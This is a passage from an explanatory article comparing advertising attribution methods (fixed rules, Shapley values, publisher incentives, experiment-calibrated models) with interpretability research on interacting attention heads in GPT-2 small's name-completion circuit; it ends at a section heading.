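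Researchers can also change which interventions they test as they go, for example to concentrate on likely failures. If they test one kind of intervention twice as often as the claim specifies, they give each of its results half the weight. They can't change the hypothesis as freely, because the guarantee covers only one quantity chosen in advance. Someone who tries 20 circuits and reports the best has to divide the error allowance by 20, and a circuit redesigned based on the results counts as another attempt.

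The result applies only to the interventions the researcher specified. In a test on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Asiaee compared the original with a version that kept half the units in one layer. The two agreed 99 percent of the time when each kept unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped with its value from another image, but only 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent. Asiaee also notes that precise estimates don't show whether an explanation captures the network's real causal structure. With enough sentences, a researcher could measure the 46.7 percent effect in GPT-2's MLP precisely and still not know that it came from a dormant direction.

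## Dividing credit among several advertisements

An experiment that withholds one ad can measure how much that ad adds to sales. But most companies run many ads at once and want to know how much credit each one deserves. When the ads interact, there are several reasonable ways to divide the credit, and the right one depends on the decision the company is making.

Suppose a company has two ads, A and B, and randomly assigns people to four groups. Out of every 100 people, 2 buy if they see neither ad, 4 buy if they see only A, 4 buy if they see only B, and 5 buy if they see both. People who see both always see B last.

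### Fixed rules

For the people who saw both ads, last-touch attribution credits B with all 5 conversions. First-touch attribution gives all the credit to the first touchpoint, so it credits A with all 5. Equal shares, also known as linear attribution, credits each ad with 2.5. For time decay, the formula is

share of touchpoint i = 2^(−tᵢ/h) / (sum of 2^(−tⱼ/h) over all touchpoints j)

Here t is the number of days between the touchpoint and the purchase, and h is the number of days the weight takes to halve. If people see A three days before B and h is three days, A gets a third of the credit, or 1.67 conversions, and B gets 3.33. If h is one day, A gets only 0.56. A very short h gives the same result as last touch, and a very long one gives equal shares.

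All four rules credit the ads with a total of 5 conversions, but the ads together caused only 3, because 2 of the 5 buyers would have bought without any ads.

### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different way for players in a cooperative game to divide what they produce together. *Shapley Value Methods for Attribution Modeling in Online Advertising* (2018) treats an advertising campaign as such a game, with channels as the players. If the channels are added one at a time, each one changes the conversion rate when it joins. A channel's Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order of adding the channels.

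Let N be the set of all n ads, and v(S) the conversion rate among people who see exactly the ads in set S. The Shapley value of ad i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the ads in S come before i. With two ads there are only two orders, so

φ_A = ½ × (4 − 2) + ½ × (5 − 4) = 1.5

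and B also gets 1.5.

The Shapley value is the only division that always satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total that the ads produce together, here 5 − 2 = 3.
- **Symmetry:** two ads that add the same amount to every combination of other ads get equal shares.
- **Null player:** an ad that adds nothing to any combination gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the company counts sales of shoes and shirts separately, an ad's credits for the two add up to its credit for all sales.

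Last-touch attribution violates symmetry in the example because A and B have identical effects but B gets all the credit. Splitting credit equally violates the null-player axiom whenever one of the ads has no effect, because that ad still gets a share.

The total credit depends on what the analyst assumes would happen without ads. Setting v to 0 instead of 2 for people who see no ads would give each ad ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, the same as equal shares. In *Causally Driven Incremental Multi Touch Attribution Using a Recurrent Neural Network*, Du, Zhong and colleagues (2019) point out that earlier systems likewise divided all of a company's orders among its ads. The system they built for the Chinese retailer JD.com divides only the estimated number of orders that the ads added.

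The formula also averages over orders that may never occur. B always comes last in the example, but its credit of 1.5 is the average of the 1 conversion it adds when last and the 2 it would add if it came first. Counting only the real order would give A 2 and B 1, which also adds up to 3. Berman (2015) warns in *Beyond the Last Touch* that this matters for search ads, which appear only after a person searches, and for retargeting ads, which appear only after a person has visited the company's site. *Shapley Value Methods for Attribution Modeling in Online Advertising* proposes an ordered version that credits a channel according to where it appears in the buyer's path.

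### Two questions with different answers

| Method | Ad A | Ad B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last touch | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| First touch | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Equal shares | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Time decay, three-day half-life | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Loss from removing the ad | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the company asks what would happen if it cut A, the answer is that it would lose 1 conversion per 100 people. The same is true of B. If it asks what A and B achieved together, the answer is 3. No single set of shares can answer both questions, because shares of 1 and 1 add up to 2. The missing conversion is the interaction, 5 − 4 − 4 + 2 = −1. For any two ads,

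sum of the two removal losses = joint increment + interaction

so the removal losses add up to the joint increment only when the interaction is zero. The Shapley value closes the gap by subtracting half the interaction from each removal loss, which here means 1 + 0.5.

When the interaction is positive, the removal losses add up to more than the total benefit. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, discusses two donors who each give $1,000 to a project that produces 15 units of benefit only if both contribute. Removing either donor loses all 15 units, so the removal losses add up to 30. The Shapley value gives each donor 7.5 units.

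The choice of method can affect an advertising budget. Suppose each sale brings $50 in profit before advertising costs, and each ad costs $60 per 100 people. The company makes $100 with no ads, $140 with one ad and $130 with both, so it should run only one. But the Shapley value credits each ad with $75, which is more than the ad costs and suggests keeping both. The removal losses correctly show that dropping either ad saves $60 and loses only $50. But if the company used those figures to justify dropping both, its profit would fall from $130 to $100, because removing the second ad loses 2 sales instead of 1.

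Weitze, a researcher at Stanford, proposes reporting bounds on an attribution instead of a single number. In this example, a natural range for either ad would be 1 (its effect when added last) to 2 (its effect when added first).

### Where the conversion rates come from

The example assumed that all four conversion rates came from a randomized experiment. Such an experiment needs a separate group for each combination of ads, which means four groups for two ads but 256 for eight, and JD.com has more than 200 types of ad. Companies therefore usually estimate the rates from ordinary records. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016), a textbook treatment, says that the rates come from the data "simply by counting".

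Counting conversions in the records brings back the confounding that misled Yahoo and Facebook. Suppose neither ad has any effect, but ad platforms tend to show the ads to people who are already likely to buy. The records could then show the same rates: 2 percent among people who saw neither ad, 4 percent among those who saw one, and 5 percent among those who saw both. The Shapley value would still give each ad 1.5 conversions per 100 people. This division would still satisfy all four axioms, because they govern only how credit is divided and can't establish whether the ads caused the conversions.

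Du and colleagues trained a neural network to predict purchases from the number, timing and type of ads each person saw, including competitors' ads, and used its predictions to calculate Shapley values. They say selection could bias the estimated effects because JD.com had not randomized who saw the ads. *CausalMTA* (2022) tries to correct for differences between users by reweighting their records before it calculates the credits. It then sets negative scores to zero, so an ad that drives customers away gets no credit instead of negative credit.

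*Shapley Meets Uniform* (Singal, Besbes and colleagues, 2022) proposes a counterfactual adjusted Shapley value. It compares what happens after a customer sees an ad with a baseline of what would have happened otherwise, because the ad should get credit only for the difference. *Making Sense of Attribution in Online Advertising*, a short account by one of the researchers in INSEAD Knowledge, gives the example of a shopper who clicks a paid link but, like eBay's customers, might have bought the product through a free link anyway.

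To estimate that difference, the researchers model the customer as moving between states, such as unaware of the product, aware of it or interested in it. They assume the customer's current state captures everything relevant about their history. Under this model, the adjusted Shapley value equals a corrected version of equal shares, which is quick to compute even for large datasets. They tested it on several million customer paths.

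This correction prevents an ad from getting credit for purchases that the model predicts would have happened anyway. The prediction's accuracy depends on how well the recorded states capture customers' intentions. If people in the "interested" state differ in how close they are to buying, and the ad mostly reaches those who are closer, it will still get too much credit. Even adjustments using Facebook's detailed records did not reliably remove this kind of bias.

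### Google withdraws four rules

*First click, linear, time decay, and position-based attribution models are going away* (Rasson, 2023) announced in April 2023 that Google would withdraw the four rules in the title. The position-based rule gave more credit to the first and last touchpoints than to the others. Fewer than 3 percent of web conversions in Google Ads still used any of the four. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reported that they would disappear completely in mid-October. Last click, a form of last touch, remained available.

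Google now uses data-driven attribution by default for most conversions. According to Google's *About attribution models*, this method uses an advertiser's own data to "calculate the actual contribution of each interaction across the conversion path". In the page's example, a woman clicks a restaurant's ads after four searches, beginning with "restaurant tuscany" and ending with one that includes the restaurant's name. Last-click attribution credits only the final search, though ads on brand searches like that one proved nearly worthless to eBay. Data-driven attribution gives some credit to each search.

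Google's data-driven method learns from people who did not buy as well as people who did, unlike the fixed rules. Google says the method compares people who saw an ad with similar people in a holdback group. Google's *Data-driven attribution methodology in Attribution (Beta)* adds that the method estimates the timing and probability of a conversion with a form of survival analysis, a technique medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Choosing the holdback group at random would remove confounding, but merely finding similar people would not.

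The formula differs between advertisers, and Search Engine Land notes that they can't see it. Google describes the method as distributing the credit for each conversion, which suggests that in the worked example it would still assign credit for 5 conversions instead of 3.

The choice of method affects an advertiser's reports and, if the advertiser lets Google set its bids automatically, how much it bids for future ads. Whoever sells the ad space can then earn more by getting more credit.

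### When publishers respond to the credit rule

Berman's 2015 paper models this problem. It involves one advertiser and two publishers, meaning companies that show ads, such as websites or search engines. Some customers, a share s, will buy regardless. The rest respond to the total number of ads they see, so that

conversion rate = s + (1 − s) × (q₁ + q₂)^ρ

where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of ads each publisher shows to each person. If ρ is less than 1, each extra ad adds less than the one before. Showing q ads costs a publisher q²/2, so extra ads become increasingly expensive. The publishers know which customers will buy anyway, but the advertiser does not.

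Berman first sets s to 0. If the advertiser pays both publishers a fixed share of every sale, each benefits from the other's ads and shows too few of its own. The advertiser would do better to pay for each ad shown. Last touch makes publishers compete for the payment, because showing more ads improves a publisher's chance of being last. This competition can raise the advertiser's profit, but if publishers can predict too accurately who will be last, they compete so hard that the arrangement breaks down. Paying by Shapley value avoids this.

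When some customers would buy anyway, last touch gives publishers a reason to target them. Above a certain value of s, publishers show more ads to these customers than to people whom the ads might persuade. Shapley payments remove this incentive in the model and are more profitable for the advertiser under a wide range of conditions, though last touch can do well if s is very small. This result assumes that the advertiser can calculate the Shapley values correctly. Berman (2016), a later version of the paper, suggests requiring publishers to run experiments to prove that their ads work. The experiments reduce revenue because some people don't see the ads, but combining them with Shapley payments still does better than last touch or paying per ad.

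The 2015 paper also analyzes a British car-rental campaign that reached 13.4 million people through eight publishers. Last-touch attribution credited 3,769 of the 6,030 conversions to one publisher that used retargeting. Berman's modified Shapley estimate moved more than 1,000 conversions to the baseline, meaning they would have happened without ads. The estimate uses observational data, so it has the problems described above. In a separate regression, no publisher significantly increased conversions, and four were associated with significantly fewer. Berman sees this as a sign that publishers targeted people who would buy anyway, but such targeting would normally make ads look more effective, as it usually did at Facebook.

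*Beyond the Last Touch* (Berman, 2018) uses a different model, in which advertisers bid for ad space and publishers have no private information. One advertiser buys ads from both publishers and competes with a local rival at each. Last touch leads this advertiser to buy too many ads, and either the Shapley value or no attribution is always at least as profitable for it. But under some conditions the Shapley value reduces the advertiser's profit and both publishers' revenue, because more accurate measurement changes the bids and therefore the prices.

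### Repeated bidding

Huang (2024), in *Attribution and Compensation Design in Online Advertising*, studies what happens when this period's credits determine the next period's bids. In a simple example, one user always buys, with or without an ad. A second buys half the time after seeing an ad and never otherwise. The advertiser uses last touch and bids $4 times the conversion rate credited to the publisher:

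| Users who see the ad | Credited conversion rate | Next bid | Conversions caused by the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 100% | $4 | 0 |
| Both | 75% | $3 | 0.5 |
| Only the second | 50% | $2 | 0.5 |

The publisher gets the highest bid by showing the ad only to the user it can't influence.

In Huang's full model, showing an ad costs the publisher whatever it could have earned from a different ad, and a user who is cheap to reach on one site tends to be cheap to reach on others. The advertiser then does best by paying a publisher only if no other publisher showed the ad before the conversion. When several publishers show the ad to the same person, that person was probably cheap to reach, so the advertiser doesn't need to pay much.

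To estimate the possible gain, Huang ran a seven-day experiment in 2023 that randomized bids for 117,905 people who visited two large publishers. Huang then simulated each payment method. In the simulations, the return on investment was 146.6 percent with the best strategy, 122.6 percent with first touch, 121.1 percent with last touch and 110.2 percent with the Shapley value. Huang estimates the improvement over standard methods at 20 to 40 percent.

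The experiment randomized the bids but did not test the payment strategies on real publishers, so the simulated gain depends on the model. It also counted visits to the advertiser's site as conversions because there were too few purchases. The gain comes from paying less for people who were cheap to reach, not from avoiding customers who would have converted anyway, because none of the 5,740 people who saw neither ad visited the site.

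Huang's strategy would be useless for describing what the ads did. In the worked example, the advertiser would pay nobody for the 5 conversions among people who saw both ads, although the ads caused 3 of them. The Shapley value describes the joint effect better, but the advertiser earns less by using it in Huang's simulation. A good way of paying publishers is therefore not necessarily a good measure of their contribution.

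### Sales that appear in another channel

All these methods divide credit among recorded touchpoints, but the records may not connect an ad to the sale it caused. Konitzer (2026), in *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal*, considers people who discover a product through an ad on a video app but buy it from a large online marketplace that they trust more. The marketplace often doesn't tell the advertiser where the customer came from. If a fraction τ of the buyers go to the marketplace, and the advertiser can trace a fraction φ of those purchases back to the app, then

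share of its sales credited to the app = 1 − τ(1 − φ)

Suppose the ad persuades 1,000 people to buy, 30 percent of them use the marketplace, and the advertiser can trace a tenth of those purchases. The app gets credit for 730 sales. If 75 percent use the marketplace and the advertiser can trace none of their purchases, the app gets credit for only 250. Switching from last touch to another rule doesn't help, because the untraced sales aren't linked to the ad. The marketplace may get credit for those sales through its own ads, much as a later attention head gets direct credit for using information that an earlier one supplied.

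An advertiser that sets its budget by these credits will spend too little on the app. In Konitzer's model, the advertiser spends only a sixteenth of the ideal amount when the app gets credit for a quarter of its sales and doubling the spending raises demand by about 41 percent. Better ads can even reduce the app's revenue if the extra customers they attract are especially likely to buy elsewhere.

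Konitzer also simulated a case in which ads caused 15 extra purchases per 1,000 people. Last touch gave an estimate of 5.5. A regression of total sales on advertising spending gave 9.7, because the marketplace's ad spending rose with the demand the app had created, so the regression credited some of the sales to that spending. A randomized experiment that counted purchases everywhere gave 15.4, with a margin of error of 1.0.

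The experiment must also count the marketplace's sales, so a company that can't link those purchases to individual people may have to randomize whole regions and compare their total sales. A test run by the app itself would miss the diverted sales if it counted only the purchases the app could track. Konitzer's evidence comes from theory and simulation, and Konitzer works at GrowthLoop, which already uses the kind of experiment the paper recommends. The paper shows how large the error could be, but not how often real customers switch channels this way.

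## Interacting attention heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit

When two ads or two attention heads interact, no single number describes what either one contributes. Researchers have studied interactions between heads most closely in GPT-2 small, in the circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They looked for heads that write the answer, then for heads that influence those, and continued toward the input. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

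| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
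| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Help to write the answer when the name movers are gone |

The S in "S-inhibition heads" stands for the subject, the person who gives the drink. These heads pass on both where the repeated name first appeared and which name it is. Wang and colleagues tested the two signals by replacing the heads' outputs with values from other sentences. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals correct, 1.77 with only the name reversed, −0.99 with only the position reversed, and −3.16 with both reversed. The interaction is 3.55 − 1.77 + 0.99 − 3.16 = −0.39, small compared with the 4.54 drop from reversing the position alone. The two signals' effects are nearly additive, so an analyst could measure them one at a time with little error.

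The circuit also suggested a way to fool the model. If the circuit works by detecting repeats, an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" should confuse the model, because both names now occur twice. With such a sentence added, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues note that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

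### Removing a whole group

The three name movers write the answer directly, so removing all of them should ruin the model's performance. When Wang and colleagues did this, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Heads that had previously contributed little became the main contributors. One of the negative name movers, L10H7, even started to help. (L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10, with both numbers counted from 0.)

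Wang and colleagues labelled eight of the remaining heads as backups. They chose heads that belonged to no other group and had a direct effect above 2 percent after the removal. They call this choice arbitrary. Four of the eight behave like name movers. Of the other four, two copy both names equally, one mostly copies "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score.

A faithfulness test would not have detected that the backup heads were missing. A smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, which fell short by 0.46. The test leaves the name movers on, and the circuit hardly needs backups while those heads are active.

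Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. Without its name movers, the smaller circuit can no longer do the task, while the full model performs almost as well as before. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so they tried a sample. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads produced only small gaps between the 26-head circuit and the model. But a search that built up subsets step by step to maximize the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's normal logit difference. So even with its backups, the circuit doesn't fully predict how the model responds when heads are removed.

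Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, automate the search for backups. They measure how much removing each head changes the model's predictions, repeat the measurement with the name movers already gone, and rank the heads by

growth = (effect with the name movers gone) − (effect in the intact model)

This takes two runs per head for each sentence, plus two shared ones, whereas the number of possible subsets doubles with every added head. A completely dormant backup head can provably get the same score as an irrelevant head on any measure based on the head's activity, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. Telling them apart requires removing something else as well.

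On Gong and colleagues' sentences, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score from the intact model and 50 percent for chance. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking was right only 40 percent of the time, so the result depends on which heads are missing. Holding the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs after the removal lowered the logit difference by another 0.90, which confirms that these heads account for much of the repair.

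The 94 percent is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the same three heads. A simpler measure, the change in each head's direct contribution, gives 97 percent. On other groups of heads, growth was positively correlated with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires knowing the primary heads in advance.

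### One head's effect, split in two

For any head, as shown earlier, noising = denoising + interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measures all three quantities for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each corrupted sentence has the same wording as the clean one but three unrelated names. For L9H9, one of the name movers, the figures are

0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281

Restoring L9H9 alone in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it alone in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Other heads show different patterns:

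| Head | Role | Denoising (pure indirect effect) | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 ranks first of the 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. L9H6 ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising, because the model does better on average when only L9H6 is corrupted.

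Heimersheim and Nanda explain one reason for such differences. A head's saved output from a clean run already reflects the computation in all the layers before it. By the time L9H9 runs, earlier heads have determined which name to copy, so restoring its output puts "Mary" straight into the corrupted run. Restoring L5H5 only supplies a signal about a repeated name. That signal has no effect because the corrupted sentence contains neither a repeated name nor a "Mary" for the name movers to copy.

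The corrupted sentence may also partly explain why L9H9's interaction is so negative. In a clean run, the negative name movers attend to "Mary" and lower that name's score, and they lower it less when a name mover stops writing the name. In a corrupted run there is no "Mary" to attend to, so they may not counteract the restored output. The paper does not test this explanation, but it finds that L10H7 switches from hurting to helping when the name movers are removed.

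Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit. Noising undervalues L9H9 and the backup heads that resemble name movers. Denoising puts only one of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads in its top 26, while noising puts all nine in its top 26.

Using more similar sentences makes the two rankings agree more closely but doesn't solve the problem. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of replacing all of them, the correlation between the rankings rose from 0.509 to 0.919. But noising left all four induction heads out of the top 26, because both versions contained a repeated name, which left less for patching to detect. With unrelated names, the correlation in the larger GPT-2 medium was 0.15.

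They also prove that the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the head's output moves between the two sentences, how far everything that bypasses the head moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the later layers respond linearly, the interaction is zero. This makes some benchmarks too easy. Of 129 small transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, 99 had essentially no interactions, so a method that ignores interactions could do well on them and still fail on GPT-2.

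### Removing 26 heads does more damage than removing all 144

In the same experiments, ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by an average of 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating just the 26 heads lowered it more in 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

The explanation is an interaction between the circuit and the other 118 heads:

loss from all heads = loss from the circuit + loss from the others + cross-interaction

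3.68 ≈ 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52

The cross-interaction is how much one group's effect changes when the other group is removed. Ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help. Once the circuit is removed, ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they are now pushing the model toward "John".

If these sentences start near the average logit difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, ablating the circuit lowers it to about −1.2, a clear preference for the wrong name. Ablating everything leaves it near −0.1, roughly as expected when no head carries any information about who is in the sentence. The drop of 4.75 is larger than the model's entire preference for "Mary" because it also includes the preference for "John" that the remaining heads then produce.

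A negative cross-interaction means that each group matters less once the other is gone. (The sign convention is the reverse of the one in the table above, where a negative interaction can indicate overlap.) Heads that work in sequence show this pattern, because removing the head that produces a signal leaves the next head with less to pass on. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have a negative cross-interaction, the largest in magnitude being −0.503.

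Components that overlap have a positive interaction. In GPT-2 small's task of completing a year, ablating the second layer's MLP reduces performance by 0.374 and ablating the third layer's reduces it by 0.517, but ablating both reduces it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two. Testing each MLP separately would miss this extra effect.

### Backups that do not respond

If the backups take over from the name movers, each backup should matter more once the name movers are removed. The table gives the loss from ablating each backup before and after that removal. The second figure is calculated by adding the reported cross-interaction to the first.

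| Backup head | Behaviour | Loss with name movers present | Loss with name movers gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| L9H7 | Writes against the second "John" | 0.34 | 0.36 |
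| L11H2 | Mostly copies "John" | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Three of the four backups that resemble name movers barely change. The largest change is in L11H2, which normally hurts the model's performance by favouring the wrong name. Resemblance to the name movers is evidently a poor guide to whether a head will replace them.

The original selection rule may be partly responsible. Wang and colleagues chose heads whose direct effect was large after the removal, not heads whose effect had grown, so a head that contributed the same amount before and after could qualify as a backup.

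This finding is compatible with the tripled contribution that Gong and colleagues measured. Their figure is a total for all eight heads, and a few of them could supply most of the increase. It also measures direct effects, whereas the losses in the table are total effects. L10H10's direct contribution can grow after the name movers are removed while its total effect stays the same, if a later head would compensate for its absence.

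### Holding later heads fixed

*Slaying the Hydra*, the October 2026 paper with the rock-throwing example, stops later heads from making up for an ablation by holding some of them at their normal values. An analyst seldom knows which heads to hold, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues score each group by its average loss over many random choices. This reverses the order of the two groups in GPT-2 small:

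| Group | All later heads free to respond | Some later heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backups | 0.74 | 0.60 |

When everything is free to respond, the backups seem about five times as important as the name movers they are supposed to back up. When later heads are held fixed, the name movers seem more important, which fits the role Wang and colleagues gave them. The backups' score of 0.74 shows that, as a group, they affect the answer even while the name movers are working, so "backup" is a misleading name for at least some of them.

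The group score of 0.14 can't be compared with L9H9's 0.294, because it comes from patching a group of heads rather than a single head, and because the corrupted sentences differ. *Slaying the Hydra* changes only the second "John" to a third name, while *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* replaces every name. Wang and colleagues got their 5 percent figure a third way, by replacing each head's output with its average over many sentences.

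Holding heads fixed is more useful for explaining this circuit than for finding new ones. The October paper also introduces a search method that learns which sets of heads to patch together. Across three models and five tasks, with one setting per model, the method scored 0.65 on a measure of how much damage removing the circuit does, compared with 0.64 for ordinary noising of one head at a time. Both scored 0.59 on faithfulness. Holding every eligible later head fixed made the search worse on all three of the paper's measures in GPT-2 and Llama, and the standard setting for GPT-2 holds none. In Qwen3, holding them fixed helped the search find task-specific heads but lowered the other two scores.

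The search does save time in a large model. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for testing every head separately.

### What single patches can miss

Suppose head A feeds head B, and describe each head's output by one number, a and b. Both are normally 0, and when a researcher changes A, B recomputes to the same value, so b = a. Two possible rules for the model's output are

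output = a + b

output = a + b + a × (a − b)

Setting A to 1 makes B equal 1 too, and both rules give 2. Setting B to 1 leaves A at 0, and both rules give 1. The extra term is zero whenever b = a or a = 0. Patching one head at a time only produces states that meet one of these conditions, so it cannot reveal the term. The rules differ when the researcher sets A to 1 and holds B at 0, where the first gives 1 and the second gives 2.

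In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate how much can go undetected in this way. They consider all rules made from powers and products of the heads' outputs up to the third degree. With two heads, such a rule has 10 coefficients. If the connections between the heads are linear, single patches can determine only 7 independent combinations of these coefficients, leaving 30 percent undetermined. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and single patches determine 16 combinations, leaving 71 percent undetermined.

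Real connections are rarely linear, which helps single patches detect terms they would otherwise miss. Single patches can completely miss only terms of the fifth degree or higher if the connection has the shape of the normalization step, and none if it has the shape of the formula that sets attention weights. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found no third-degree rule that single patches missed entirely, although they tested whole attention layers, not single heads. But single patches gave weak evidence about the kind of term in the example. In 171 of the runs, that term's mean square was over ten times larger when the researchers patched both sites at once.

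A hidden interaction may still be small, so Kadu and colleagues applied the interaction formula directly to pairs of an S-inhibition head and a name mover in GPT-2 small. When they altered only the S-inhibition head, they held the name mover at its normal output. They tested 256 combinations of altered outputs for each pair and sentence. In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by 2.62 percent of its typical size, or about 0.007 logits. The largest change in a run was typically 17.4 percent. The changes were also small in a preregistered repeat with 24 new sentences. They had hoped to compare these pairs with unrelated heads, but most of the changes there were too close to the computer's rounding error.

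For this connection, a researcher could have measured a name mover's effect alone and reused the figure after altering an S-inhibition head, with little error. Estimating the interaction from single patches would have worked much worse. A third-degree rule fitted to the single-patch data typically missed the true value by 7.45 logits, while assuming no interaction missed by 0.010.

This result is compatible with the large interaction of 1.236 for the S-inhibition head L8H6 because the two experiments test different things. Kadu and colleagues forced the name mover to give a chosen output. S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, and therefore what they write. Forcing the output blocks that effect. Their experiment shows that the two heads' outputs nearly add up once the model has written them, but it doesn't test whether one head changes what the other writes.

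### Joint tests of ads and heads

L9H9's denoising score of 2.575 is what the head adds when it comes first, to a run where everything else is corrupted. Its noising score of 0.294 is what it adds when it comes last, to a run where everything else is intact. Similarly, the ads in the earlier example added 2 conversions when first and 1 when last. If L9H9 and the rest of the network were two players sharing credit, the head's Shapley value would be the average of its two scores, about 1.43. That average would divide the total fairly, but it wouldn't predict the effect of removing the head or of restoring it.

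An advertiser could even see a reversal like the one in the 118 other heads. Suppose a shop's television ad prompts people to search for running shoes, and many of them click on the shop's search ads. If the shop stops buying search ads, some of those people may click on a rival's ad instead, including a few who would have gone straight to the shop if they hadn't seen the television ad. The television ad then increases sales when the search ads are running and reduces them when they are not. A test under only one of these conditions would give a result that is correct for that condition but wrong for the other.

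Both fields therefore need experiments that change two things at once, but these experiments are much harder to run in advertising. Each of an advertiser's four groups adds noise, so detecting an interaction as large as one ad's own effect takes about four times as many people in total as detecting the ad's effect. In the Yahoo example, a reliable test of one ad took two groups of a million people, so testing for an interaction of that size would take four groups of two million. Kadu and colleagues could measure changes of less than a hundredth of a logit by running the same sentence four times.

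Networks have too many combinations of heads to test them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which a researcher could test in full, but about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Testing pairs can't reveal an interaction that appears only when three or more heads change together. Each of the methods above narrows the search. Wang and colleagues removed heads that seemed to do the same job, Gong and colleagues started from primary heads they already knew, and the October search learned which sets to try. An interaction between heads that nobody tested together can still go unnoticed, however little compute each test takes.

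## Meta and Amazon calibrate attribution to experiments

Advertising platforms can't easily run an experiment on every campaign, because each experiment withholds ads from people the advertiser wants to reach. Attribution scores are easy to compute for every campaign, but they are often wrong. To calibrate them, a platform runs experiments on some campaigns, learns how the scores differ from the measured effects, and corrects the scores of the other campaigns accordingly.

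The simplest correction is to multiply attribution counts by a single number. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, last-touch attribution credits a campaign with 1,000 conversions and an experiment finds that it added 900, so the advertiser multiplies later last-touch counts by 0.9. In Kellogg Insight's *Here's a Cost-Effective Way to Tell If Your Digital Ads Are Working* (2024), the marketing professor Brett Gordon describes advertisers who already do this informally. After one experiment shows that last click doubled the true figure, they halve all their last-click counts. A single multiplier works only if the later campaigns have the same error as the one tested.

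### One experiment as one training example

*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) replaces the single number with a model trained on many experiments. Each randomized campaign is one training example, and the model learns to predict the incremental conversions per dollar that the experiment measured.

Some of the model's inputs, such as targeting settings and bidding strategy, are known before a campaign starts. Others are known only afterwards, including the share of the test group that converted, the share that saw the ad, and the number of last-click conversions. None of these inputs require a control group, so a platform can calculate them for a campaign it never tested and use the model to make a prediction. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

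The researchers have ties to Meta and Amazon, which both sell the ads that these methods evaluate. Moakler works at Meta, which owns Facebook. Gordon and Zettelmeyer used to work for Facebook three hours a week and now hold positions at both Northwestern University and Amazon, although they describe this work as unconnected with Amazon. They also helped write Amazon's attribution paper, whose authors all work at Amazon or did the research there.

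### Why a biased score can predict well

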